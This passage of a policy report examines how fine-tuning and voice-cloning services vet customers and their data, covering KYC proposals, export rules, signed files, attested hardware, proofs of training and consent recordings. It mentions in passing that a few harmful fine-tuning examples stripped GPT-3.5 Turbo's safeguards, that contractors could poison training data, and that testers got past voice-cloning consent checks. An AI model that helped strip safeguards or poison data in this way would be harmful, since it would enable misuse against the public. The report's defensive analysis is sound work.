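The model also had to meet technical conditions that Commerce would publish later, which it suggested might include the amount of computing used in the model's original training. A threshold based on original training would have suited fine-tuning well, because a powerful model would stay above it no matter how small the later job was. But Commerce probably had much larger projects in mind. Its four examples involve companies training models or paying for the computing to do it, with no mention of adapting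 a finished model.

It's less clear whether a fine-tuning service would have counted as a cloud provider under the rule. The definition covered services on which customers can run software they choose. The furniture shop only uploads a text file and gets access to a model, so a service that offered nothing else might not have qualified. But in one of Commerce's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, which is close to what a fine-tuning service does. Microsoft and Amazon also rent out servers, so they would have had to comply for at least that part of their business.

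Read literally, the proposal could have required a report within 15 days when a furniture shop in Lyon fine-tuned a large enough model. The report would have had to include the shop's payment details, the estimated number of calculations, the start and end dates, and any recent security incidents involving access to models, but not where the training examples came from or what they trained the model to do. Commerce might have received many reports about harmless shops and had no way to identify a malicious customer among them.

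The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), an industry group, proposed in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud providers be able to satisfy the reporting duty by relying on customers' own certifications about their models. Providers would not have had to inspect their customers' work, but a malicious customer could have signed a false certificate. The certificate might still have been useful later as evidence that the customer had lied.

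AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. The training-report requirement relied on an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity requirements relied mainly on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so they could have survived the change of administration. There is no clear sign that Commerce has adopted either part since.

### Egan and Heim's threshold

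Three months before Commerce published its proposal, Egan and Heim proposed that the government require KYC only for customers whose use of computing power reached a threshold. The threshold would initially be about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. A cloud provider could measure this without looking at the customer's data, because it already bills by the hour for each chip, and multiplying those hours by the chip's speed gives the number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

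A customer near the threshold would have to identify its directors, board members and beneficial owners, give the owners' home addresses and nationalities, and explain broadly what the computing was for. The cloud provider would check the answers against government registers and sanctions lists, watch for changes in use and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Unlike Commerce's proposal, the plan could cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

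The high threshold had practical advantages. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or well above it, so cloud providers would have few borderline cases. The burden would fall on a handful of rich companies. They acknowledged that smaller, specialized models could already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but thought that a threshold low enough to catch every such model would collect too much information to be useful, so they left those risks to other safeguards.

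Fine-tuning uses far less computing than the threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, 250 million times the $0.20 that Qi and colleagues paid to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. If cost is a rough guide to computing, a customer could run that job more than 100 million times before reaching the first warning. Fine-tuning needs so little because someone else has already paid for the model's original training. A malicious customer who fine-tunes a powerful model gets the benefit of that training without appearing in the records of whoever supplied the computing for it.

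Egan and Heim also suggested combining their plan with the 2021 executive order, so that every cloud customer would get a light check and only the largest would get a full one. The light check might cover people who fine-tune models on rented servers, but cloud providers would probably learn little more about them than AI companies already learn from their own ID checks.

### Government restrictions in 2026

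The Trump administration tried a much stricter form of customer vetting in June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from using two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, which a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies could now use. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, remained unavailable.

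The episode shows how hard it is to apply a rule about people to a provider that mostly knows its customers as companies. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone who used the models, including the foreign employees of American firms. It withdrew the models from everyone, which suggests that it could not tell American and foreign users apart quickly enough. The administration was worried about cyberattacks, and the episode did not specifically concern fine-tuning.

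Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was choosing customers one company at a time, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI did not want government approval to become the long-term norm either, and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. By December 2026 both companies had released newer models to the general public, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A short list of approved customers can greatly reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but it also excludes nearly every legitimate customer, including small businesses such as a furniture shop.

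In November 2026 the Commerce Department again addressed who rents computing power, this time through an export control rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to prevent customers from getting around limits on chip exports by using the chips remotely in a third country. American export controls had not previously barred data centers from offering such access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

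Since the new rule took effect on November 19, companies have needed a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing to certain foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines these customers as companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of combined chip speed, which corresponds to several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips.

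In effect, this creates a know-your-customer duty, because a data center operator has to find out where a customer's parent company is based. The operator doesn't have to find out what the customer is training. A Chinese-owned firm that rents a few chips to fine-tune an open-weight model is far below the threshold, and an American firm can rent any number of chips.

### Customers the rules would miss

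The table applies each measure to a customer who uses a provider's service to train a powerful model on ten harmful examples.

| Measure | What triggers it | Effect on this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 identity duties | A foreign customer or owner with a cloud account | Identifies a foreigner, if the service counts as cloud infrastructure; exempts an American |
| Commerce's 2024 training reports | A foreign customer training a large, risky model | Might produce a report on a foreigner, but not on the data |
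| Egan and Heim's plan | Computing on the scale of GPT-4's training | None |
| June 2026 restrictions | Any use of the restricted models | Excludes nearly everyone |
| November 2026 export rule | Large amounts of computing for companies based in listed countries | None |

The exemption for Americans is a serious gap because a fraudster in Ohio can maliciously fine-tune a model with the same ten examples as one abroad. The exemption made more sense for Commerce, whose authority came from an executive order about foreign hackers, than it would for a fine-tuning service trying to protect its model.

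Intermediaries complicate matters further. Suppose an American agency fine-tunes models for clients overseas. The agency is the cloud provider's customer, and its own identity and ownership may raise no concerns. Commerce's reporting duty covered training "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, but only if the provider knew about it. Knowledge included deliberately ignoring the obvious, though the provider might have had no reason to suspect a foreign client if the agency uploaded every file from an office in Chicago.

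A foreign customer could also set up an American shell company, but under Commerce's proposal they would have needed an American to pose as its owner, because the cloud provider had to determine whether the beneficial owners were American. Some commenters on an earlier version of the plan expected it to fail for this kind of reason, arguing that malicious hackers were savvy enough to avoid identity verification.

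### The case for KYC

KYC may be more useful after misuse than before it. Commerce's proposal required providers to record the internet address and time of each sign-in, which could help distinguish the thief from the account's owner in a case of stolen credentials like Storm-2139. These records are useful only if the provider keeps them long enough, since a customer might use a fine-tuned model for months before anyone notices the harm.

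The risk of being traced may also deter some people, particularly employees and established businesses with a reputation to lose. The evidence from banking is mixed. The 1985 penalty made banks report more, but Egan and Heim don't show that it reduced money laundering, and some customers responded by hiding their transactions better. Deterrence is likely to be weakest against someone who uses a stolen account or lives where the provider can't easily sue.

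A customer whom one fine-tuning service rejects for uploading harmful examples can try another the same day, and no provider can solve this problem alone. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers share information to catch customers who split a large project among several companies. The same arrangement could help fine-tuning services recognize a banned customer. They suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both of their lists without revealing the rest. American competition law may restrict what rivals can share, though the authorities have said that well-designed exchanges about cybersecurity threats are unlikely to raise competition concerns.

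Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If one service wrongly bans a customer, they can normally go elsewhere, but a shared list could exclude them from every service at once. The furniture shop might be listed because a thief used its account, and it would then need a way to find out who reported it and clear its name.

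## Can a customer prove where its data came from?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft check who a customer is but don't ask where its training examples came from, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have required cloud providers to ask. A customer could offer several kinds of evidence, from a promise in a contract to a mathematical proof that a particular file produced a particular model. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to fake.

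| Form of proof | Who vouches | What a provider can check | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual promise | The customer | Nothing about the data | The customer is honest, or worth suing |
| Source record | The customer and its suppliers | Contracts, licenses and consent forms | The documents are genuine and match the file |
| Signed file | Whoever holds the signing key | The file is the one the signer signed | Only the named signer has the key |
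| Data signed at capture | The maker of the camera or other device | Which device recorded the data, and when | The device signs only what it recorded |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker | Which program turned which input into which output | Nobody has tampered with the machine |
| Proof of training | Nobody; the checker relies on statistics or cryptography | Which file produced which model | The file is what the customer says it is |

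The proofs that are hardest to fake, such as attested hardware and proofs of training, show what happened to data after someone collected it. They may not be the most informative, because a provider's doubts are mostly about how the customer got the data.

### Promises and records

Suppose a hospital wants a model that rewrites doctors' discharge notes in plain language. The hospital's training file contains 2,000 notes, each paired with a version a patient could follow.

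At a minimum, the hospital can promise that it has the right to use the notes. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires each customer to guarantee that it holds "all rights, licenses, and permissions required" for the material it submits. If a patient sued OpenAI over the notes, the hospital would have to defend OpenAI and pay any damages. The agreement normally limits what a customer can owe to the amount it paid in the previous twelve months, but that limit doesn't apply here. OpenAI protects customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Under its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers lose that protection if they had no right to use their fine-tuning files to produce the output.

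These terms give an established hospital good reason to check its rights to the data before uploading anything. But they don't require the hospital to show OpenAI any evidence, and they would do little to deter a fraudster with a false name and no assets.

With a source record, the provider can at least read where the customer says the data came from. The hospital's record might list the departments and dates the notes came from, the people who wrote the plain versions, the patients' consent forms, and the software used to remove patients' names.

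China has detailed rules about such records. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to train on data from lawful sources. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652, 2025), a national standard from China's market regulator, SAMR, sets out which records companies should keep. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and is recommended rather than mandatory.

A company that follows the standard records the web address of anything it takes from a website. For data from another organization, it records the names of the dataset and the organization and keeps a legally valid contract, license or authorization. For data from its own users, it keeps a record of their authorization. Personal information requires the person's consent or another legal basis, and sensitive personal information normally requires separate consent. These requirements apply to fine-tuning as well as to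 a model's original training.

The standard goes further than OpenAI's contract by requiring the company to review a supplier's promises and the evidence behind them, and to keep a record of the review. The company must also record which AI service and version produced any model-written examples, which could help if that model passed on traits that a reader of the text would not notice.

To check compliance, an assessor samples at least 1,000 processed examples of each type and looks for a label that gives the source. The assessor also reads the company's contracts and logs. The standard doesn't include a step for contacting the hospital or its patients, so a well-forged consent form would probably pass.

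Some of the standard's other requirements fit small fine-tuning jobs poorly. For example, data of the same type should come from several sources, each supplying at least 1 percent. On a strict reading, a furniture shop that trained only on its own emails would not comply.

A company should also reject any source in which illegal or undesirable content exceeds 5 percent. In the hospital's file, 5 percent would be 100 lines, ten times as many as Qi and colleagues needed to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The company still has to filter the data it accepts, and that filter provides the real protection. "Undesirable" also has a political meaning. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the 2024 draft by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

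Records are often wrong even when nobody is lying. The Data Provenance Initiative, which audited more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites had license omission rates above 70 percent and error rates above 50 percent. A customer who copies a dataset's license from the site where they downloaded it can pass on a false statement in good faith. Evidence directly from the person with rights in the data, such as the spoken consent that some voice-cloning services ask for, avoids such copying errors.

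### The hospital signs its file

The provider also needs to know that the file it received is the one the record describes. The hospital can show this with a hash and a digital signature.

A hash function, H, turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that has the same code. The hospital first calculates the code for its finished file, D. It then signs the code with a private key, k, a secret number that only the hospital should have:

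σ = Sign(k, H(D))

The hospital sends the provider the file and the signature, σ. It also sends a certificate from a certificate authority, an organization that confirms who owns a key. The certificate links the hospital's name to a public key, K, which anyone can use to check the hospital's signatures but not to create them. The provider calculates the hash of the file that arrived, D′, and runs the check:

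Verify(K, H(D′), σ)

If someone has changed a dose in one of the notes from 5 milligrams to 50, H(D′) differs from H(D) and the check fails. If the check succeeds, the provider knows the file is identical to the one the hospital signed. It also knows the hospital's name from the certificate, not just from the account that uploaded the file.

Many other things could be wrong with the file without affecting the result.

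| What happened | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changed a dose after the hospital signed | Yes |
| A doctor wrote the wrong diagnosis in a note | No |
| The patients never agreed to this use | No |
| A contractor added poisoned lines before the hospital signed | No |
| An employee with access to the key wrote harmful examples | No |
| A thief copied the key and signed a different file | No |

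The check depends only on the file's contents and the key, so it can't show that the notes are true, that the hospital may use them, or that a model can safely learn from them. In the contractor's case, a successful check would only confirm that the poisoned lines had arrived unchanged. The thief's case resembles Storm-2139's use of stolen credentials, because the data would appear to the provider to come from a real hospital, even though the hospital had signed nothing.

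*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a more thorough version of this procedure. The guidance advises organizations to sign the original data and to have each person who revises it, including for fine-tuning, sign their revision. It also advises them to keep the history in a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, and to consider asking outside suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known tampering.

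This kind of history would make the hospital's signature more useful. Suppose a contractor wrote 300 of the plain-language versions and signed them, the hospital's privacy office signed the file again after removing names, and a doctor signed the final version. If the model later misbehaved, the hospital could compare the three versions and find the first one that contained the suspicious lines. If it had only the final signature, the hospital would have to suspect everyone who had handled the file.

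CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which is advisory and sets no penalties. Fine-tuning services could check signatures at very little cost, but Microsoft's automatic check at upload doesn't include signatures.

### Photos signed by the camera

A file can be changed without anyone noticing until someone signs it, and a device can shorten that period by signing data as it records it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for doing this with photos and other media. According to Nikon's manual, its cameras can attach a tamper-resistant record of the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. Like the hospital, the camera needs a certificate from an outside vendor.

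If the hospital were training a model on photographs of wounds, these records could help show that its own staff took the pictures on particular days and didn't copy them from the web. They couldn't show that a photo's medical description was correct or that the patient had agreed. The NSA guidance recommends such records but warns that they don't, by themselves, show whether the content is true. For example, a photo of a staged scene can have an accurate record of when and where it was taken.

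Nikon introduced C2PA image signing on its Z6 III camera in August 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). After a photographer showed that Nikon's cameras could sign images fraudulently, the company confirmed that it would revoke all the C2PA certificates it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. A fault in a device can therefore cast doubt on honest photographers' pictures as well as forged ones, because a checker can't tell which signatures to trust.

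A more routine difficulty is that people often crop or resize images before training, and the camera's signature doesn't match the new file. The NSA guidance suggests storing each altered version as a new entry and documenting the change, so a checker can follow the history back to the original.

Signing at capture is of little use for most of the fine-tuning jobs that customers run on language models, because the examples are text that people typed, edited and copied between systems. The emails that the furniture shop's buyers wrote, for instance, didn't come from a sensor that could have signed them.

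### Attested hardware

A customer may also need to prove how it prepared its data. The hospital has to remove patients' names before it uploads the notes, and it can't show the provider the originals to prove that it did.

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that other software can't read or change. The processor can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of what ran there, which someone elsewhere can check. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for language models, built from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. It can attest to preparing data and to fine-tuning and testing a model.

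If the hospital used the system to remove names, the protected environment would load the original notes, hash them, run the name-removal program and hash the result. The processor would sign a report containing both hashes, a measurement of the software and a challenge number that helps the provider recognize a reused report. The provider would compare the second hash with the file it had received and the software measurement with the values it expected, without ever seeing the original notes.

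Large datasets complicate the process because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where someone could alter a record after the system had hashed it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the program uses it. Training usually takes records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order, so they multiply the records' codes together instead:

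MSH = ∏ᵢ h(dᵢ ‖ i)

Here dᵢ is record number i, the symbol ‖ joins the record to its number, and h turns the pair into a large number. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, which has a limited set of numbers, so the result stays a fixed size. Because multiplication gives the same answer in any order, including each record's number lets a checker detect whether someone has swapped two records.

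The researchers report that the system adds less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations. They tested fine-tuning on three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, with about 52,000 training examples. The slowdown is much larger when the system hashes records one by one during a task that requires little other computing. Calculating simple statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, although hashing the whole collection in protected memory took three seconds. These comparisons leave out any slowdown from the protected environment, because the researchers measured both times inside it.

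The hospital's small file would fit easily in protected memory, so the provider would have less reason to worry about cost than about whether the original notes were real. The attestation identifies those notes only by their hash. If the hospital had invented them, the system would still accurately attest that it had removed the names. Someone the provider trusts would have to vouch for the originals, perhaps by signing them.

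The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments and use stolen attestation keys to run AI workloads without Nvidia's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope, as do Chantasantitam and colleagues.

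The value of an attestation to a fine-tuning provider therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. A hospital that prepares its notes on its own server has full physical access to it, so the provider still has to trust the hospital. An attestation from a data center that the hospital's staff can't enter would be stronger evidence, but the provider would still have to trust the people who run the data center.

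### Proof of training data

A provider that runs a fine-tuning job already knows which file it used. Proofs of training are more useful to people who didn't observe the training, such as a regulator or someone who buys access to the finished model, and the hospital might want one too. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, warn that a fine-tuning service could skip part of a customer's data without the customer noticing, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check the service's work. A provider would need a proof of training from a customer mainly if the customer had trained a model elsewhere and wanted the provider to train it further or run it.

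*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how a trainer could convince an outside checker that a model was trained on a particular dataset. The trainer hands over a transcript that contains the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The checker could repeat the whole training run and compare the results, but this would take about as much computation as the original run, so the researchers looked for tests that need less.

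They found that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they measure this as:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a high M suggests that the model has seen d. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, M was highest on average at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the text. Checkpoints that a trainer invents or takes from another training run don't show this pattern. The checker needs to test only about 1 percent of the data, and the new tests add around 1.3 percent to the computation used for the original training.

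A dishonest trainer might try to find a different, innocent-looking dataset that would explain the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the order of training depend on the data. The trainer hashes every example, joins the codes together with a random number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The number s determines the order in which the model sees the examples. Changing one character of one example changes s and reshuffles them all, so a false dataset would almost certainly produce an order that doesn't match the checkpoints.

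The tests are weaker when the trainer uses extra data without reporting it, because the checker can't test whether the model remembers text the checker has never seen. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added 5 percent computer code to one of 18 segments of a training run. The memory test found nothing unusual, but an abnormally large change in the model's parameters revealed the addition, and the checker could confirm it by retraining that segment. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still escape detection, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't yet detect hidden triggers or copyright violations.

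This is a serious weakness for fine-tuning, where ten harmful examples can be enough. Small files also undermine the ordering test, because ten examples have only 3,628,800 possible orders and a dishonest trainer could try values of r until the order they wanted came up. The test also needs at least two checkpoints for each pass through the data, but Microsoft's service saves only one. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so it could not cover the kind of fine-tuning for which OpenAI required an ID.

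Zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptography instead of statistical signs. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and the model's starting parameters without revealing them. It then writes each training step as a long list of equations and proves it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. If the proofs cover every step from the starting model to the finished one, the trainer can't secretly train on ten extra examples, because the resulting parameters wouldn't satisfy the equations.

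*VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this approach to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes between 122 and 249 seconds per training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the hospital's job went through the 2,000 notes three times, eight notes at a time, it would have 750 steps. At those speeds, training would take two or three minutes and the proofs would take 25 to 52 hours.

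*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that ties the proof to records of the data's origin and takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. It would cut the hospital's proving time to between 3.5 and 6.5 hours. Xia and colleagues list the tested model's size as unreported, so the comparison may overstate the system's speed advantage. The final proof for a whole job is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can verify it in less than 0.2 seconds.

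A hospital could probably spend two days of computing on an important model. A service that runs thousands of jobs would find this much harder to justify, especially since the strongest commercial models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. Memory is also a constraint, because proving one step for a model of 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

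*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers it impractical to prove every training step for large language models. Instead, it proves that the finished model gets a certain score on text that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the model. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the time doesn't grow with the length of training. But the proof only covers the model's performance and doesn't show which data trained it.

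*ZKPROV* (2025) is closer to what a medical regulator might want, because it aims to prove that an answer came from a model trained on an authorized dataset. The researchers used a model fine-tuned on 800 medical examples, and a proof for one dataset took about 0.8 seconds. Someone still has to decide which datasets to authorize. For the hospital's notes, that person would need the consent forms and source records, which the proof was meant to make less important.

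### The customers it helps

Provenance records help most when the customer has been deceived. Suppose the hospital's file grew to 100,000 lines and a dishonest contractor poisoned 250 of them. A random spot check of 100 lines would probably miss them all. If signed records showed which 2,000 lines came from the contractor, the hospital could check that batch separately. One in eight of its lines would be poisoned, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include several. The hospital could also remove the batch and retrain on the other 98,000 lines.

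The records would support an investigation but might not prompt one, because the reviewer would need a reason to look at that contractor and would have to recognize a poisoned line. For this purpose, having each supplier sign its own batch would help the hospital more than a zero-knowledge proof of the training, because the signatures would cover the stage where the tampering happened and would cost almost nothing.

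A careless customer gets a more modest benefit. A furniture shop that has to state who agreed to the use of each batch of emails may discover that nobody asked the buyers. A contractual promise is less likely to reveal this, because an employee can accept the terms without looking at the emails. However, better records don't prevent a model from losing safeguards when it is fine-tuned on harmless examples.

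Provenance checks are least effective against a malicious customer, who can truthfully sign their own harmful examples. Signed records may still help the provider decide afterwards whether the customer was malicious or deceived. If the customer blames a contractor, the provider can ask for the version of the file the contractor signed.

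## How do voice-cloning services check consent?

The hospital's signature on its training file doesn't show whether any patient agreed to have their notes used for training. Voice-cloning companies partly solve this problem by asking the speaker to record a statement of consent, then comparing the voice in the statement with the voice in the training data. This comparison keeps out most ordinary impostors, but it is much less reliable against synthetic speech and has no close equivalent for text.

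### Microsoft's process

Suppose the hospital wants its automated phone line to use one nurse's voice. It can use Microsoft's professional voice service to fine-tune a speech model on her recordings, and the model can then read any text aloud in a voice close to hers.

The hospital first has to apply to Microsoft, which offers the service only to customers that work with its account teams. Each customer may use the service only for the purpose it selected at registration. Microsoft prohibits any use that is not on its published list, which includes phone systems, audiobooks, advertising and reading aloud material that the speaker wrote.

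The nurse then records a statement. According to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*, she gives her first and last name, names the hospital, and says she is aware that it will use recordings of her voice to create and use a synthetic version. The hospital uploads the statement and types in her name and its own, which must match what she said. It can add the training recordings only after Microsoft's system has accepted the statement.

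Microsoft may automatically transcribe the statement to confirm that the nurse followed the script. It may also compare her voice with randomly selected audio from the training data to confirm that they match "with reasonable confidence." Microsoft's use of "may" leaves it unclear whether every job gets both checks. But its *Are you talking to me?*, which announced the service's general release, describes the voice comparison as happening before a customer can start training.

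Microsoft also asks for new consent when the purpose changes. In a trial version of the service, the nurse would record 20 to 50 samples and the hospital would get a simple voice for demonstrations. Before the hospital could use that voice on its phone line, she would have to record a second statement acknowledging the wider use.

The same kind of check applies to personal voice, a Microsoft feature that can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. If a customer builds an app that lets people copy their own voices, each person must record the statement. Under Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, they must also agree that Microsoft may compare the recording with their training audio. The check therefore covers the customer's own users, about whom providers of text models usually know very little.

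As an exception, Microsoft doesn't require separate consent recordings from the people in a video when a customer uses personal voice to dub it into another language. The customer must keep sole control of the copied voices, but Microsoft otherwise relies on the customer's word.

A successful match shows that the same person speaks in both recordings. It doesn't show that she gave her real name, because Microsoft's instructions don't include checking the speaker's ID. It also doesn't show that she agreed to the use of those particular recordings. If the hospital added audio from the nurse's private calls, her voice would still match.

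Someone other than the speaker may also have rights in a recording. An actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines as Bugs Bunny for an AT&T store in Dallas. A voice comparison could link those lines to the actor, but it couldn't show whether Warner Bros., which owns the character, had given permission.

### How speaker verification works

Speaker verification turns each recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that represents the characteristics of a person's voice. Research systems often compare two voiceprints, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

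s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in a and b. If we treat a and b as arrows, the bottom is the product of their lengths, and s measures how closely they point in the same direction. For example, s is 24/25, or 0.96, for the voiceprints (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Real voiceprints contain many more numbers.

The system accepts a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition* describes a general-purpose verification service. Its scores range from 0 to 1, and the default threshold is 0.5. The table applies the guide's example scores to the nurse.

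| Speaker in the training audio | Score | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 0.8 | Accept | The hospital can train the voice she agreed to |
| Someone else | 0.2 | Reject | The hospital can't copy that person |
| Someone else | 0.6 | Accept (a false accept) | The hospital can copy someone who never agreed |
| The nurse | 0.4 | Reject (a false reject) | The hospital can't proceed, although she agreed |

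A higher threshold produces fewer false accepts and more false rejects. Microsoft suggests a high threshold for banks and a lower one for devices that only personalize content. A consent check seems more like the bank's case, because a false accept harms someone who may not know the service exists, while an honest customer can usually fix a false reject by recording again. Microsoft's consent instructions don't include the threshold or the error rates.

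False rejects can have trivial causes. Microsoft gives the example of a caller with a sore throat. Runway, an AI video company, has people read a consent script in its web app before it copies their voice. It advises those who fail to look for background noise, a poor microphone, or a difference in tone or pace between the consent recording and the voice sample. Microsoft tells customers to record the consent statement in the same surroundings and style as the training data, presumably to avoid such problems.

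Microsoft had not tested its general-purpose service on people with speech disorders, although one approved use of a custom voice is to help people with speech impairments communicate. The check may therefore be least predictable for some of the people who would benefit most from a custom voice. Microsoft had scheduled the general-purpose service for retirement in September 2025, according to Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on its support forum. Microsoft's consent instructions still describe matching the speaker to the training data.

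### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI also asks for two recordings, one of the speaker's consent and one sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. It offers voice cloning only to eligible customers, who have to contact its sales team, and each organization can create at most 20 voices from recordings. OpenAI rejects the sample if the speaker isn't the person in the consent recording, but it doesn't describe how it compares the two.

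In OpenAI's script, the speaker says they own the voice and consents to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. The check fails if the speaker changes any of the wording. The script doesn't name the speaker or the customer, so if the nurse read it, the recording alone wouldn't show that she had agreed to let the hospital use her voice. OpenAI partly makes up for this by tying each uploaded consent to one customer project. Microsoft's version would still be better evidence of what she had agreed to in a later dispute.

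Any OpenAI API customer can also create a voice from a written description, without a consent recording. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person. Because the process doesn't use anyone's recording, OpenAI has no sample to compare with a consent statement.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, puts more weight on the speaker being present. In xAI's *Custom Voices*, the company describes a two-stage check. The speaker reads a phrase aloud while software transcribes it and checks the words in real time. The software then compares the speaker's voiceprint with one from the full recording. The phrase in xAI's demonstration, "My voice is my key," doesn't mention copying a voice or who will use it, so reading it would be better evidence of presence than of informed consent.

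xAI states that customers can't copy a voice from an existing recording or copy someone else's voice. The company hopes to serve people who have lost the ability to speak, but someone who had already lost their voice couldn't read the required phrase aloud, even if they had hours of old recordings.

The check may also differ between customers. xAI's developer guide, *Custom Voices*, says enterprise customers can create voices through the API and lists the audio file as the only required item. Those customers may face other checks or contract terms, but the guide doesn't describe any.

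| Service | Who can use it | What the speaker says | What the service compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, professional voice | Approved customers, for approved purposes | Own name, company's name, awareness of the synthetic voice | Statement and random training audio |
| OpenAI, voice from a recording | Eligible customers | A fixed phrase that names OpenAI | Statement and sample |
| xAI, through its website | Customers in the United States, except Illinois | A phrase read live | Phrase and full recording |
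| Runway | Users of its audio tool | A script confirming ownership and consent | Statement and sample |

### The Consumer Reports test

Many services had much weaker checks in March 2025, when Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The assessment covers Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to copy an employee's voice from publicly available audio.

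Brookman (2025), the group's director of technology policy, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that the researchers succeeded easily with four of the six services. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. This is about as much evidence as a provider gets from a contractual promise about training data.

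Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami reported that researchers got past Resemble AI's check, which didn't reliably distinguish a live speaker from recorded audio. Descript's check was harder to defeat but was still vulnerable to synthetic speech from other services. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards."

Descript's weakness means a careful service depends partly on its competitors. If one company clones voices for anyone who ticks a box, its output can undermine another company's consent recording.

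Descript also shows why a provider needs to check consent and identity separately. It had one of the better consent checks in the test, yet it was among four services that required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. Consumer Reports recommended that services have the speaker read a unique script to help establish consent, and collect credit card details to help trace the customer.

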